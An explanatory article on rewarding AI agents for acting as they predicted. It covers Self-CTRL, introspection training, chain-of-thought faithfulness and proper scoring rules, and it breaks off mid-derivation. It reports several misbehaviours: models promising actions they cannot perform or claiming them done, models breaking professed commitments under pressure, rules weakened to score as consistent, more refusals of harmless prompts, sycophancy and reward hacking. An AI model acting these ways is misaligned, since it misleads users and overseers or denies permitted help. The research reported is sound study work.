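# Rewarding AI agents for acting as they predicted, and whether it makes them rigid

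## What it means to reward an agent for acting as it predicted

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal through a series of steps with little human help. Most current agents are built around a language model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists memory, a computer interface and web browsers among the tools that developers give them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as performing its tasks "adaptively", because the intermediate outcomes are uncertain. An agent that books travel, for instance, might search timetables, compare fares and buy a ticket, and it has to react to what it finds at each step.

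An agent's policy is the rule that turns everything it has seen so far into a choice of action, or into probabilities over several actions. In a language model, the policy is encoded in billions of numerical weights, which nobody sets by hand. Reinforcement learning is one way to set them. The agent attempts a task, a person or a program gives the attempt a score, called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

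Usually the reward depends on the result, such as whether the ticket is valid. It can also depend on how two things the agent produced at different times relate to each other. Suppose the travel agent states, before it opens a timetable, that it will book the nine o'clock train. That statement is a self-prediction, an agent's forecast of its own later behaviour. Afterwards a checker compares the statement with the booking and pays more the better they match. A payment of this sort is a consistency reward. Developers would normally add it to the reward for the task itself:

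total reward = task reward + *w* × consistency reward

The consistency weight *w* sets how much a match counts relative to doing the task well. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) give a general version of this sum in *Position*. They warn against dropping the task term, since a model trained on consistency alone could become overcautious, with behaviour that is consistent but unhelpful.

*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) built such a reward for language models. The model describes how it handles a class of requests, such as those that encourage discrimination, and separately responds to a concrete request from that class. It produces each answer without seeing the other, and a judge, which may be code or a language model, scores whether the description predicts the behaviour. An agent at work often has its earlier prediction in the text it reads before acting. It can match the prediction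 by looking it up, so a match in that case is weaker evidence that the agent knows anything about itself.

### Forecasts, plans, promises and votes

"I will book the nine o'clock train" can be a forecast, a plan or a promise, and a simple consistency reward is the same for all three if the agent then books that train.

*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) prompts a model to name the first, second or third word of an answer it has not yet written, or to estimate how likely it is to choose each side of an ethical dilemma after reasoning step by step. These are purely forecasts. They are good if they are accurate, and they don't oblige the model to act as it predicted. Scoring methods called proper scoring rules give a forecaster the best expected score when it reports its honest probabilities, provided it cannot affect the outcome.

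A declaration is an agent's statement of the plan or rule it will follow, which an overseer can check against its later behaviour. In *Intention*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) compared a shopper's list with one made by a detective following the shopper. The two lists may contain the same words. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) explains that when list and basket disagree, the detective corrects the list, while the shopper corrects the basket. Training can likewise fix a mismatch by changing what a model says about itself (explanation training) or what it does (behaviour training).

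How often agents do what they declare depends a good deal on how closely the act follows the statement. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents departed from a decision in less than 2% of cases when they stated it in an explicit tag just before acting. Agents follow plans with several steps much less reliably. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had a generic agent work from its own plan. It carried out the declared steps in order in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark, and generally did so less often when the plan was longer.

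A high or low figure does not by itself show how well the agent did. Oota and colleagues score the quality of a plan separately from adherence to it, because an agent can faithfully carry out a poor plan. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) reports this pattern in simulated auctions. When a plan named a dollar amount, the model's bid matched it almost exactly (correlation of 0.97 to 0.99), and the model's errors came from its choice of plan.

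A promise involves a second party. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a commitment as something a debtor owes a creditor, with a triggering condition, a time window and terms of release. An agent that merely narrates its next step ("let me check that") has not made a promise. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), held that the person who receives a promise gains temporary authority over the promiser's choice in that matter. So an agent that learns something new may drop a plan on its own judgment, but it should ordinarily ask to be released from a promise.

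AI models sometimes promise things they have no means of doing. For example, a chatbot may offer to remind a user tomorrow, even though it may not run again until the user writes. Tang and colleagues tested four small open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with no tools and no information about when they would run. In 45.9% of responses, the models promised something they could not do or reported it as already done; a frontier model did so in 4.4%. Training a model's behaviour cannot give it an ability it lacks, so either the model has to stop making the promise or the developer has to supply a scheduler.

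The term "self-consistency" is also confusing, because much of the literature uses it for something unrelated to self-description. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) used it for a kind of vote that samples many chains of reasoning for one question and takes the most common final answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which a vote over 40 samples raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. Voting can help even a model that is right only 30% of the time, as long as its wrong answers vary enough that the right answer is still the most common.

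Agreement in such a vote is independent of accurate self-prediction. If a model predicts that it will answer "A" six times in ten, and it does, its self-prediction is perfect even though its samples often disagree. Pres, Li and colleagues use "self-consistency" more broadly still, for any relation that should hold between a model's outputs on related inputs. One of their examples is giving the same answer whichever opinion the user voices. The match between a self-description and later behaviour is a special case.

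### Predictable to whom

An agent can predict its own behavior well and still be hard for its overseer to predict. For example, the prediction "I will do whatever seems best at the time" nearly always comes true, but it is useless to anyone else. Conversely, an overseer with good records can predict the behavior of an agent that has no idea what it will do.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared these routes across nine behavioural tests and twelve models. They measured how often each model behaved in a certain way under various conditions, for example how often it abandoned a correct answer when a user pushed back, and correlated those rates with the predicted rates. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions tracked the measured rates perfectly, and 0 would mean they didn't track them at all.

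| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with measured behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given its own measured history | 0.19 |
| A separate model, given the same history | 0.28 |
| Average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

The last row doesn't require asking the tested model anything. Much of these models' predictable behavior was common to AI assistants in general, and each model's self-reports added very little to predictions of the behavior specific to it.

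Researchers disagree about whether models have privileged access to information about themselves. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour, and it did so better than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) interprets this as a sign of internal access. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Song and colleagues replied that models are generally better at predicting models similar to them, and that a model is most similar to itself.

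This dispute matters less for oversight than one might expect, because an overseer needs a statement that lets someone else predict what the agent will do, however the agent arrived at it. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres and colleagues judge an explanation by how well an outside simulator can use it to predict the model. Their example is a model that refuses prompts if and only if they contain the word "bomb". The policy is poor, but a statement of it is an excellent explanation, because an auditor who reads it knows where the policy will fail.

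### Why developers want self-descriptions that hold

The most obvious use is auditing. Blandfort and Pawar point out that behavioural tests cover only a small fraction of the settings a deployed model may meet, and that tests for long tasks with tools take a lot of resources to build. If a model described its own behaviour reliably, an auditor could ask it how it would act in the settings the tests don't cover.

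At present, asking an agent how committed it is to compliance does little to predict whether it will comply. In the tests in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), every model professed a strong or absolute commitment in every run, then broke it under pressure in between 2.9% and 6.2% of runs, depending on the model. Because the models professed commitment every time, their answers could not be used to identify the runs in which they would break it. A more specific question, such as asking the agent to recall the policy for the case at hand, might do better, but the study did not try it.

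Users have a similar interest. They rely on a model's explanations when deciding whether to trust its output, so an explanation unconnected to the model's behaviour misleads them. Pres, Li and colleagues argue that it would be worth losing some accuracy to get a model that explains itself consistently, because opacity keeps current systems out of high-stakes work.

Coordination is a reason that predates language models. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) argue that people who depend on one another can plan their own actions only when they can predict what the others will do. They cite the airliner's flight management system, which in some situations left pilots wondering what the automation was doing and what it would do next.

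Pres, Li and colleagues raise an objection to their own proposal. Strong pressure to be consistent across many contexts might favour a stable internal model of "who I am", which could help a system recognise when someone is testing it. They do not consider this decisive, because a model that describes itself reliably should also be easier to oversee. Klein and colleagues raise the concern that making agents more adaptable may make them less predictable. If so, rewarding predictability could make agents somewhat less adaptable.

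### Rigidity

An agent is rigid if it doesn't change its behaviour when it receives information that should change it. An agent that keeps its course when nothing relevant has changed is merely steady. Rigid agents miss warranted deviations. A deviation from a prediction or plan is warranted if new information justifies it, judged by the purpose of the task.

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) uses "rigidity" in a different sense. Its term "preference rigidity" means keeping the same preferences and decision patterns across tasks, but an agent with fixed preferences may still readily change its actions as the facts change. Unchanging behaviour also doesn't prove rigidity. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1, by now an old model, gambled in the role of a poor person. The risk it took had almost no correlation with the number of rounds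 played (0.032), and the paper presents this as a sign of rigid beliefs. That interpretation holds only if the outcomes gave the model a reason to take more or less risk as the game went on.

The train booking shows how a consistency reward can push an agent towards rigidity. The agent has predicted that it will book the nine o'clock train, then learns that the train has been cancelled, though the website still sells tickets for it. A coach would still get the traveller there on time. Suppose arriving on time earns a task reward of 1, and matching the prediction earns a consistency reward of 1, weighted by *w*. Booking the coach then earns 1, and booking the train earns *w*. If *w* is 0.5, the coach earns more, but if *w* is above 1, training favours the worthless train ticket. The prediction then works like a commitment device, an arrangement by which someone restricts or penalises their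 own later choices.

A plain match score penalizes an agent equally for deviating with good reason and for deviating on a whim. The score in *CivBench* (2026), a test in which agents play the strategy game Civilization VI, has this limitation. It measures whether an agent carried out its stated commitments within ten turns, but not whether they still made sense by then.

However, an agent can be consistent without being rigid. It can predict that it will book "the nine o'clock train, or the coach if the operator cancels it". If the train is cancelled and it books the coach, it has acted as it predicted while responding to the cancellation. If it didn't foresee the cancellation, it could still announce that its prediction no longer holds. Klein and colleagues give the example of drivers rushing someone to hospital, who might switch on their emergency blinkers to warn others that they are no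 longer predictable.

A rigid agent can also get good results. An agent that always books the nine o'clock train will serve its traveller well on every day the train runs, and it would get full marks on a test made up of ordinary days. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) describes the software equivalent, an agent that repeats the same call after an error. Until the error occurs, this agent looks the same as one that would have tried something else.

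An agent does not become more adaptable just by changing course often. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) used a game in which the most valuable target shifted from time to time. People tend to persist with a target long after it has stopped being the best one, but Centaur, a language model trained on data from psychology experiments, switched more often than the task required. An agent that switches like this is hard to predict and no more adaptable, because its changes do not follow the information it receives.

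A consistency reward depends only on whether an agent's behaviour matches its prediction, not on how the match came about. The travel agent can earn more of it by learning to foresee that it will take the coach on days when the operator cancels the train, or by never taking the coach. The reward may therefore improve the agent's self-knowledge, or it may just make the agent's behaviour easier to predict. Blandfort and Pawar found a mild form of this problem when they fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour. Self-prediction improved within a narrow range, but the behaviour also changed, so each tuned model was partly describing how it had behaved before tuning. Pres, Li and colleagues leave open when consistency training makes a model more robust and when it induces what they call "harmful rigidity".

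## Training language models to match their own descriptions

A consistency reward can improve a model's self-knowledge or change its behaviour, depending on which of the model's outputs the training can alter. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres and colleagues made that choice adjustable, so their experiments show the effects of training a model's explanations and of training its behaviour. They worked mostly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from 2024.

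### How Self-CTRL works

Each training example pairs a question about how the model handles a type of request with a concrete request of that type. A consistency function scores the model's two answers high if its description correctly predicts its response and near zero if it doesn't.

The training algorithm uses this number to adjust the model through a policy gradient, a standard method in reinforcement learning. The method samples an output, calculates which small change to the weights would make that output more probable, and moves the weights in that direction, further when the score is higher. *Self-CTRL* samples two outputs, so the change has two parts:

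change in weights ∝ consistency score × (behaviour term + explanation term)

The behaviour term, ∇ log *p*(response | request), is the gradient of the log-probability that the model assigns to the sampled response, and it makes that response more probable. The explanation term, ∇ log *p*(description | question), does the same for the sampled description.

A mixing weight, λ, divides the training between the behaviour and explanation terms. The behaviour term has weight λ and the explanation term has weight 1 − λ, so λ = 0 trains only explanations and λ = 1 trains only behaviour. This weight is separate from the consistency weight *w*, which sets how much consistency counts relative to the task.

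Only the behaviour term rewards the model for changing how it acts. When λ is 0, the model can raise its score only by describing itself more accurately. Its responses may still drift, because the same weights produce both the responses and the descriptions. To limit the drift, Pres and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the original model's responses.

Suppose the model describes itself as refusing to write insults, but it usually writes them when a user asks. In behaviour training, the algorithm holds this description fixed and samples eight responses to such a request. If two of them refuse, those two score above the group's average and become more probable, so the model becomes politer. In explanation training, the algorithm holds the most probable response, an insult, fixed and samples eight descriptions. Those that allow insults become more probable, so the model becomes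 more candid about its behaviour.

### Coins with a hidden bias

In the first experiment, code could compute the consistency score exactly. Pres and colleagues invented 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.9, and fine-tuned the model to imitate them. They prompted the model to write out 100 flips of a given coin or to write a short program that specifies the coin's probability of heads. The fine-tuning data contained flips for every coin but programs for only half of them, so the model never saw the other coins' probabilities stated.

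The fine-tuned model could imitate the second half of the coins but could not describe them. Pres and colleagues then applied explanation training to 40 of those coins and kept ten aside for testing. If the model's own flips came up heads a fraction *h* of the time, and its program stated a probability *p*, the score was:

score = *h* log *p* + (1 − *h*) log(1 − *p*)

This is a proper scoring rule, so the score is highest when *p* = *h*. If 70 of 100 flips are heads, a stated probability of 0.7 scores −0.61, 0.5 scores −0.69 and 0.9 scores −0.76. The reward applied only to the program, so the model could raise its score only by describing its flips more accurately. If the behaviour term had been active, the model could also have raised its score by making its flips more one-sided.

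The researchers measured the fit between stated and actual biases with a form of R², which is 1 for an exact match, 0 if the statements do no better than giving every coin the average bias, and negative if they do worse. On the ten test coins, the fit between the model's stated biases and its own flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64. An "oracle" model trained on the true biases of the other 90 coins reached 0.62 on the same ten. The model therefore learned to describe unfamiliar coins about as well by checking its descriptions against its own behaviour as the oracle did by training on true biases. Ten coins are too few to show that 0.64 is better than 0.62.

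On the 40 coins used in training, the fit rose from −0.23 to 0.65. This is a large gain, but the self-descriptions were still far from exact, even for such a simple behaviour.

### Rules about refusing

In the second experiment, the descriptions were plain-English rules about when the model refuses requests. Pres and colleagues took the requests from SpecEval, a dataset for testing whether models follow stated principles, and sorted them into ten categories such as privacy, hate speech and civil liberties. For each category, the model had to state in two or three sentences what it would write, what it would not, and under what conditions.

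No program can compute whether a response follows a rule like that, so a jury of eight copies of the original model judged it. Four were instructed to favour one moral theory each (utilitarianism, deontology, virtue ethics or care ethics), and the other four to reject one each. Each juror read the rule, the request and the response, then answered whether the response complied. The consistency score was the average probability the jurors gave to "yes". Jurors with opposed values should agree about whether a response follows a precise rule, but disagree if the rule is vague, such as "be good and respectful".

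In one test prompt, a user whose family could not agree on holiday plans asked the assistant to decide for them and to write a message telling the family that the assistant would hear no more objections. The prompt belonged to a category covering AI identity and human control over AI. Before training, the model's rule for this category prohibited claims to be conscious or to control physical devices. The model then announced a beach holiday in Hawaii, and no juror thought this followed the rule.

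After explanation training, the model still drafted a plan for the family. Its rule now excluded things like instructions for hacking credit card systems, and all eight jurors found the plan compliant. After behaviour training, the model's rule was against expressing personal opinions. It declined to decide for the family but offered to suggest compromises, and seven of the eight jurors found this compliant.

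Explanation training had made the rule match the model's action by weakening the rule. An auditor would have to notice what the new rule left out to learn that the model had no stated objection to making decisions for people. The jurors' instructions were to reject any rule that was irrelevant to the request, but they still gave full marks to one about credit cards. A rule could evidently get a perfect consistency score without helping anyone predict this response.

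Pres and colleagues therefore tested the rules with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from outside the training. In one test, Gemini read a rule and wrote new requests close to the line it drew, some that the model should refuse and some that it should answer. Refusal accuracy is the share of the first group that the model did refuse. In another test, Gemini predicted the model's behaviour on 400 borderline requests, with and without the rule. The simulatability gain is the share of Gemini's errors that the rule removed:

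gain = (accuracy with rule − accuracy without rule) / (1 − accuracy without rule)

A negative gain means the rule misled Gemini. The researchers also measured how often the model carried out harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, and how often it refused harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

| | Before training | Explanation training (λ = 0) | Mixed (λ = 0.5) | Behaviour training (λ = 1) |
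|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal accuracy | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Simulatability gain | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.66 | −0.29 |
| Successful HarmBench attacks | 15% | somewhat below 15% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Refusals of harmless prompts | 1% or 3% | 3% | 7% | 10% |

Explanation training produced much better rules, while behaviour training produced a much safer model. Mixed training achieved most of both improvements. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stayed within about two percentage points of the original 62% in every case.

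The drawback of behaviour training was that the model refused more harmless requests. Pres and colleagues give the refusal rate before training as 3% where they discuss explanation training and 1% where they discuss behaviour training. Behaviour training at least tripled the rate from either starting point. They describe this as a small shift, but a user who is refused one harmless request in ten would probably notice.

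Although behaviour training was meant to make the model follow its rules, it lowered simulatability gain, mostly because the model became easier to predict without them. Without the rule, Gemini's accuracy was 73.0% for the original model, 73.2% after explanation training and 78.5% after behaviour training. The gain of −0.29 after behaviour training implies that Gemini's accuracy fell to roughly 72% when it read the rule. Pres and colleagues suggest that the untrained rules were so vague that a model could satisfy them by becoming generically cautious, which an outsider can predict without reading the rules.

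This is some evidence that behaviour training narrows what a model does, but it doesn't show that the consistency reward was responsible. The researchers also trained a comparison model whose judge scored its responses without reference to any rule. Gemini could predict that model's behaviour 81.5% of the time, so ordinary training towards responses a judge approves of made behaviour at least as uniform as training with the consistency reward did.

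### Consistency without content

A model is perfectly consistent if it claims to refuse every prompt and does so, or if it claims to "be safe" and acts on its own interpretation of safety. Like the second model, the models in Pres and colleagues' early runs often described themselves too vaguely. They gave the same general principle for every category of request, and no one could
predict a refusal from it.

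Some of their fixes made the descriptions more specific. They merged SpecEval's overlapping principles into broader, non-overlapping categories so that the same rule would not fit all of them, and they asked for concrete criteria rather than principles. They also used the jury instead of a single judge, because a single judge might interpret "be safe" as permitting almost any refusal.

Two other measures kept the behaviour useful. During behaviour training, another judge penalised refusals that the stated rule did not call for, and its judgment had 0.4 times the weight of the jury's. The researchers also continued ordinary instruction training alongside, to keep the model from refusing everything. Both measures reward helpfulness, as the task reward does when it is added to a consistency reward. They prevented the collapse, but the model still drifted towards refusal, as the WildChat figures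 show.

Pres and colleagues consider the question they put to the jurors the biggest limitation of their design. They wanted jurors to estimate how likely a response was, given the rule, but the small models they used as jurors did this badly, so they asked whether the response complied with the rule instead. Many different responses comply with a rule against credit card hacking, so knowing the rule isn't enough to predict which one a model will give.

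The method also failed on a second model, Qwen3-8B, which complied with nearly everything in the training data. The jury was almost unanimous from the first step and consistency was high, but only because the model hardly ever refused, so vague and precise rules earned similar scores. Consistency then rose and levelled off at about 0.8, as it had for Llama, while outsiders gained little from reading the rules. Pres and colleagues recommend adding prompts near the boundary, so that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies. A travel agent trained only on days when the trains run would have the same problem, because its record would not distinguish "I book the nine o'clock train" from "I book the nine o'clock train unless it is cancelled".

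*Self-CTRL* ends with a warning that its method may favour behaviour that is easy to explain, and so discourage strategies that work well but are hard to put into words. It adds that the loss of performance in its setting was limited, citing the MMLU and WildChat results. But neither test calls for much strategy, since MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions and the WildChat test only counts refusals. The warning applies more to agents that plan, negotiate or write software over many steps, which *Self-CTRL* did not train.

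### Consistency as a general training objective

*Self-CTRL* implements part of a broader programme that Pres, Li and colleagues proposed in a March 2026 position paper. They argue that standard training misses many failures because it scores each answer separately. For example, a model might agree with one user who says the flavouring MSG is safe and with another who says it is harmful. Each answer may look acceptable, and a reader can see that the model is echoing its users only by comparing the two. They propose scoring groups of answers by whether the right relation holds between them.

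Their basic consistency function requires that if the inputs meet one condition, the outputs meet another. The score is 0 when this holds and −1 when it fails. For the MSG questions, if the questions differ only in the opinion the user reveals, the answers must have the same meaning.

Pres, Li and colleagues distinguish invariances, where an output should stay the same despite an irrelevant change in the input, from equivariances, where the output should change to match a change in the input. For instance, a model that learns a new fact should begin to reject statements that contradict it.

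A consistency reward can require an agent to change its actions as well as keep them the same. An invariance would require the travel agent to book the same train whether the traveller writes politely or curtly, while an equivariance would require it to switch to the coach when the operator cancels the train. A reward with both conditions would penalise a rigid agent. However, somebody has to specify which changes in the input should change the action, and a reward that only checks whether the action matches the prediction doesn't include this.

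The paper suggests ways to train a model's self-descriptions to match its behaviour, and vice versa. A model could learn to estimate its own chance of answering a question correctly, with a proper scoring rule as the consistency function. It could also write prompts that it expects would make it break a given rule. Developers could run those prompts to check its predictions, then train the model to resist the ones that worked.

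Pres, Li and colleagues suggest that the two directions reinforce each other, because well-behaved models are easier to explain and explainable models are easier to control. The results of *Self-CTRL* only partly support this. Mixed training did well on both safety and simulatability, but each gain in safety reduced simulatability somewhat.

One practical objection is that the approach only moves the difficulty, since someone now has to define the consistency function and collect suitable groups of inputs. Proponents reply that checking whether two answers are consistent is much easier than writing consistent answers, and that current models can do the checking. But the *Self-CTRL* jury took a lot of design work, which suggests that the objection still has some force.

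Another objection is that larger general-purpose models trained on more data have often overtaken models with hand-designed structure. The paper accepts this history but argues that its own kind of structure is different, because it constrains what a model outputs without changing its architecture.

The objection closest to rigidity is that consistency constraints might hurt performance on tasks that reward local flexibility or sensitivity to context. Pres, Li and colleagues do not argue for perfect consistency, and they describe when consistency training does this kind of harm as "an open empirical question". They kept that sentence unchanged from the March draft to the version published at the ICML conference in July.

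The published version adds a warning that consistency training can amplify sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment* found this in tests of seven methods on 108 deliberately misaligned models. However, the same training generally reduced reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in the scoring).

### Training the description alone

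If explanation training delivered most of the benefits, developers could get reliable self-descriptions without putting any pressure on behaviour. In an early attempt, *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) recorded how models responded to various prompts, then trained each model on about 30,000 questions about its own responses. The questions asked, for example, what the second character of a response would be or whether the model would choose the more wealth-seeking option. The model had to answer without first writing out the response. On types of task it had not trained on, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. The method failed when models had to predict something about a long output, such as a story.

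Training a model on records of its own behaviour also changes that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem, because training has to arrive at a description that is still true after the model has changed. In their tests, models that learned to predict their responses to single prompts did not get better at predicting their general tendencies. *Self-CTRL* avoids outdated records by sampling new behaviour throughout training, but this takes more computation.

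Stale records may matter less than this suggests. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer to an exam question would change if a hint in the question, such as "Hint: A", were removed. The correct explanations came from the original model and were not updated during training, while a penalty kept the model's behaviour close to the original's.

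The model's behaviour still drifted somewhat during training, and its explanations tended to match the new behaviour. Suppose the original model answered A with the hint and B without it, so the model was trained to say that removing the hint changes its answer. If the trained model now answers B either way, it tends to report that its answer would stay the same. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79% of the time on these exam questions, 82% on moral judgments of stories from Reddit, and 63% on refusals.

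The effect reversed without the penalty on behavioural drift. To find out why, Guo and colleagues regenerated the explanations at every training step and randomly made a chosen fraction of them wrong. The model learned to explain its current behaviour when at least 70% of the explanations were right but not when 60% were, though this threshold is not universal. The effect persisted when every explanation came from a Llama model that agreed with Qwen on only 53% of examples, but the accuracy of Qwen's explanations of itself fell from 88% to 69%. A further experiment with different learning rates produced evidence against their account, so they suspect other factors are involved too.

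The most useful finding for developers is probably that explanations changed along with behaviour when Guo and colleagues gave models unrelated training on warm, empathetic dialogue, which tends to make them more sycophantic. If this holds more widely, a model could report side effects of its training without anyone preparing new explanations. Blandfort and Pawar's results are less encouraging, perhaps because they asked about broad tendencies, whereas each of Guo and colleagues' models learned to answer one narrow type of question.

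A model's report may also be accurate without being caused by the internal state it describes. According to Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, ordinary fine-tuning taught models to base their reports on signals that merely correlated with that state. Such reports become unreliable when the correlation breaks. The researchers got better results, particularly on unfamiliar data, when they altered the internal values and trained the model to report the altered ones.

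Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, reached a similar conclusion. Reinforcement learning made three families of open models better at predicting their own behaviour, such as whether an edit to the prompt would change their answer, and some of the skill carried over to other tasks. But the gains did not consistently come from access to the model's own decision process. That may not matter to an overseer as long as the predictions are right, but it gives the overseer less reason to trust them in a new setting.

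A newer approach separates the part of the model that reports from the part that acts. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) added an observer role to Qwen3.6-27B and trained it to answer questions about what the assistant did. The observer earns a reward when checks against the assistant's behaviour confirm its answer. Across five tests not used in training, the observer scored 0.907 and a separate model that read the transcripts scored 0.828, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. The assistant also became easier for other methods to monitor, even though the reward was for the observer's answers. These scores show that monitors made fewer mistakes, but they do not measure whether the assistant's behaviour became more uniform.

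Hase and Potts (2026) measured the two effects separately in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They trained the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. For example, a model might read an exam question with a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. A second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning and predicts what the first would have answered without the remark. If the prediction is right, the training reinforces the reasoning. If it is wrong, the first model rewrites the reasoning to admit the professor's influence. The training allows the model to keep deferring to professors, as long as it discloses this.

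For remarks of this kind, the simulator's accuracy rose by about 35 points. On one dataset, it caught 87% of influenced answers, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. The improvement was much smaller for remarks against an answer, and only about two points when the changed question was a related one, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most. The training usually lowered the model's accuracy on the questions themselves by one or two points.

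To check where the gains came from, Hase and Potts used another simulator that was given the model's answer but not its reasoning. If only the reasoning had improved, this simulator should have done no better than before, and that was the result in six of eight comparisons. In the other two, it improved because the model's answers had become more consistent from one question to the next. In those cases, the model got part of its reward for informative reasoning by becoming more predictable.

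Both exceptions came from the experiments with related questions. To keep the model's behaviour stable, the researchers mixed in some of its own earlier answers, but they used fewer in these experiments (20%, compared with 80% in the experiments with added remarks). This may have let the model's answers drift, although the two sets of experiments also differed in other ways.

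## Why payment for accurate self-prediction favours narrow behaviour

A consistency reward can narrow an agent's behaviour even if the agent forecasts honestly and knows itself perfectly. This happens because of how probability forecasts are scored, and it affects people as much as machines.

### What an honest forecast earns

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Suppose an agent gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on to the actions it might take, then takes action *i*. Two common rules are:

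logarithmic score = log *p*ᵢ

quadratic score = 2*p*ᵢ − (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …)

The logarithmic rule scores the agent by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave its action. A probability of 0.8 scores −0.22, and a probability of 0.2 scores −1.61.

Let S(*p*, *q*) be the expected score of forecast *p* when the true probabilities are *q*. A rule is proper if no forecast has a higher expected score than *p* = *q*, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a lower expected score. Both rules are strictly proper, as the coin example from *Self-CTRL* illustrated for the logarithmic rule.

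This guarantee applies to forecasts of the same behaviour. An agent that controls its behaviour can also compare different behaviours, each forecast honestly. An honest forecast has an expected score of S(*p*, *p*), usually written G(*p*). Under the logarithmic rule, G is minus the entropy, and under the quadratic rule it is the sum of the squared probabilities.

| Probability of the likelier of two actions | Logarithmic score of an honest forecast | Quadratic score of an honest forecast |
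|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | −0.61 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | −0.33 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

All four agents in this table have equally accurate information about their own behaviour. The last one receives the highest reward because its behaviour is completely predictable.

Every other proper rule has the same problem. If the forecast stays fixed, the expected score is an average of the scores for the possible outcomes, so on a graph it is a straight line in *q*. An honest forecaster always gets the highest of these lines, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines can only bend upwards. G, the honest forecaster's expected score, is therefore convex, so a mixture of two behaviours never earns more than the better of the two. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses the theorem that a rule is strictly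 proper if and only if its G is strictly convex. A strictly convex function is highest at a corner, where one outcome is certain. An agent that forecasts its own actions can reach this maximum by making that outcome certain, but a weather forecaster can't, because she doesn't control the weather.

### Predicting one's own working day

*Predicting Own Action* (Oka, Todo and colleagues, 2014) studies this problem in crowdsourcing, where a company pays many people for small jobs. In its example, a worker will photograph a place tomorrow, either by day or by night, and the company wants to know which. A daytime visit is worth 10 to her in sun, 5 in cloud and 0 in rain. A night visit is worth 0, 5 and 8 respectively. She expects sun with probability 0.7, cloud with 0.2 and rain with 0.1. Today she declares how likely she is to go by day, and tomorrow the company pays her according to a strictly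 proper rule.

If her forecast can earn her at most 5, her best plan is to go by day unless it rains. She declares a 90% chance of a daytime visit and expects a total of 13.33, including 4.53 for the forecast. Going by day whatever the weather would bring her 13. If the maximum is 10, going by day unless it rains brings 17.86, and going by day whatever the weather brings 18. She then goes by day even in the rain, making a visit worth nothing to her instead of one worth 8. The two plans bring the same total when the maximum is about 8.5.

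The smaller payment affects her too. On cloudy days she has no preference, so without a payment she might flip a coin. With the payment, she does better by always going by day when it's cloudy, because that makes her easier to predict.

Oka and colleagues prove that only a strictly proper rule guarantees that every worker's best declaration matches what she then does. If the company wants reliable declarations, it must therefore accept some loss of this kind, but the loss cannot exceed the maximum payment.

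Oka and colleagues also simulated workers with eight possible actions who had planned for four scenarios and then met a fifth. As the payment rose, workers declared fewer actions and more often kept to one of them in the unexpected scenario, even if another action was worth more to them. Oka and colleagues count this as a success because the company had prepared for the declared actions, but a developer who would have preferred the better action would consider it rigidity. The amount of narrowing depended partly on how thoroughly workers optimised, since those who chose their declaration with a quick, approximate method kept more actions open than those who found the best one.

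### The price of staying responsive

A simpler example shows how large the consistency weight *w* must be to make an agent rigid. An agent chooses between actions A and B. On ordinary days A is worth 10. With probability *e*, a signal arrives showing that A is worth only 2 that day and B is worth 10. The agent forecasts its action before it knows whether the signal will arrive. Its total reward is the task reward plus *w* times the logarithmic score of its forecast.

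An adaptive agent does B when the signal comes. It always gets 10 from the task, but its honest forecast has to give B a probability of *e*, so it loses *w* × H(*e*) in score, where H is the entropy:

H(*e*) = −*e* log *e* − (1 − *e*) log(1 − *e*)

A rigid agent always does A and forecasts A with certainty. It loses nothing in score, but it loses 8 whenever the signal comes, or 8*e* on average. Rigidity therefore earns more when:

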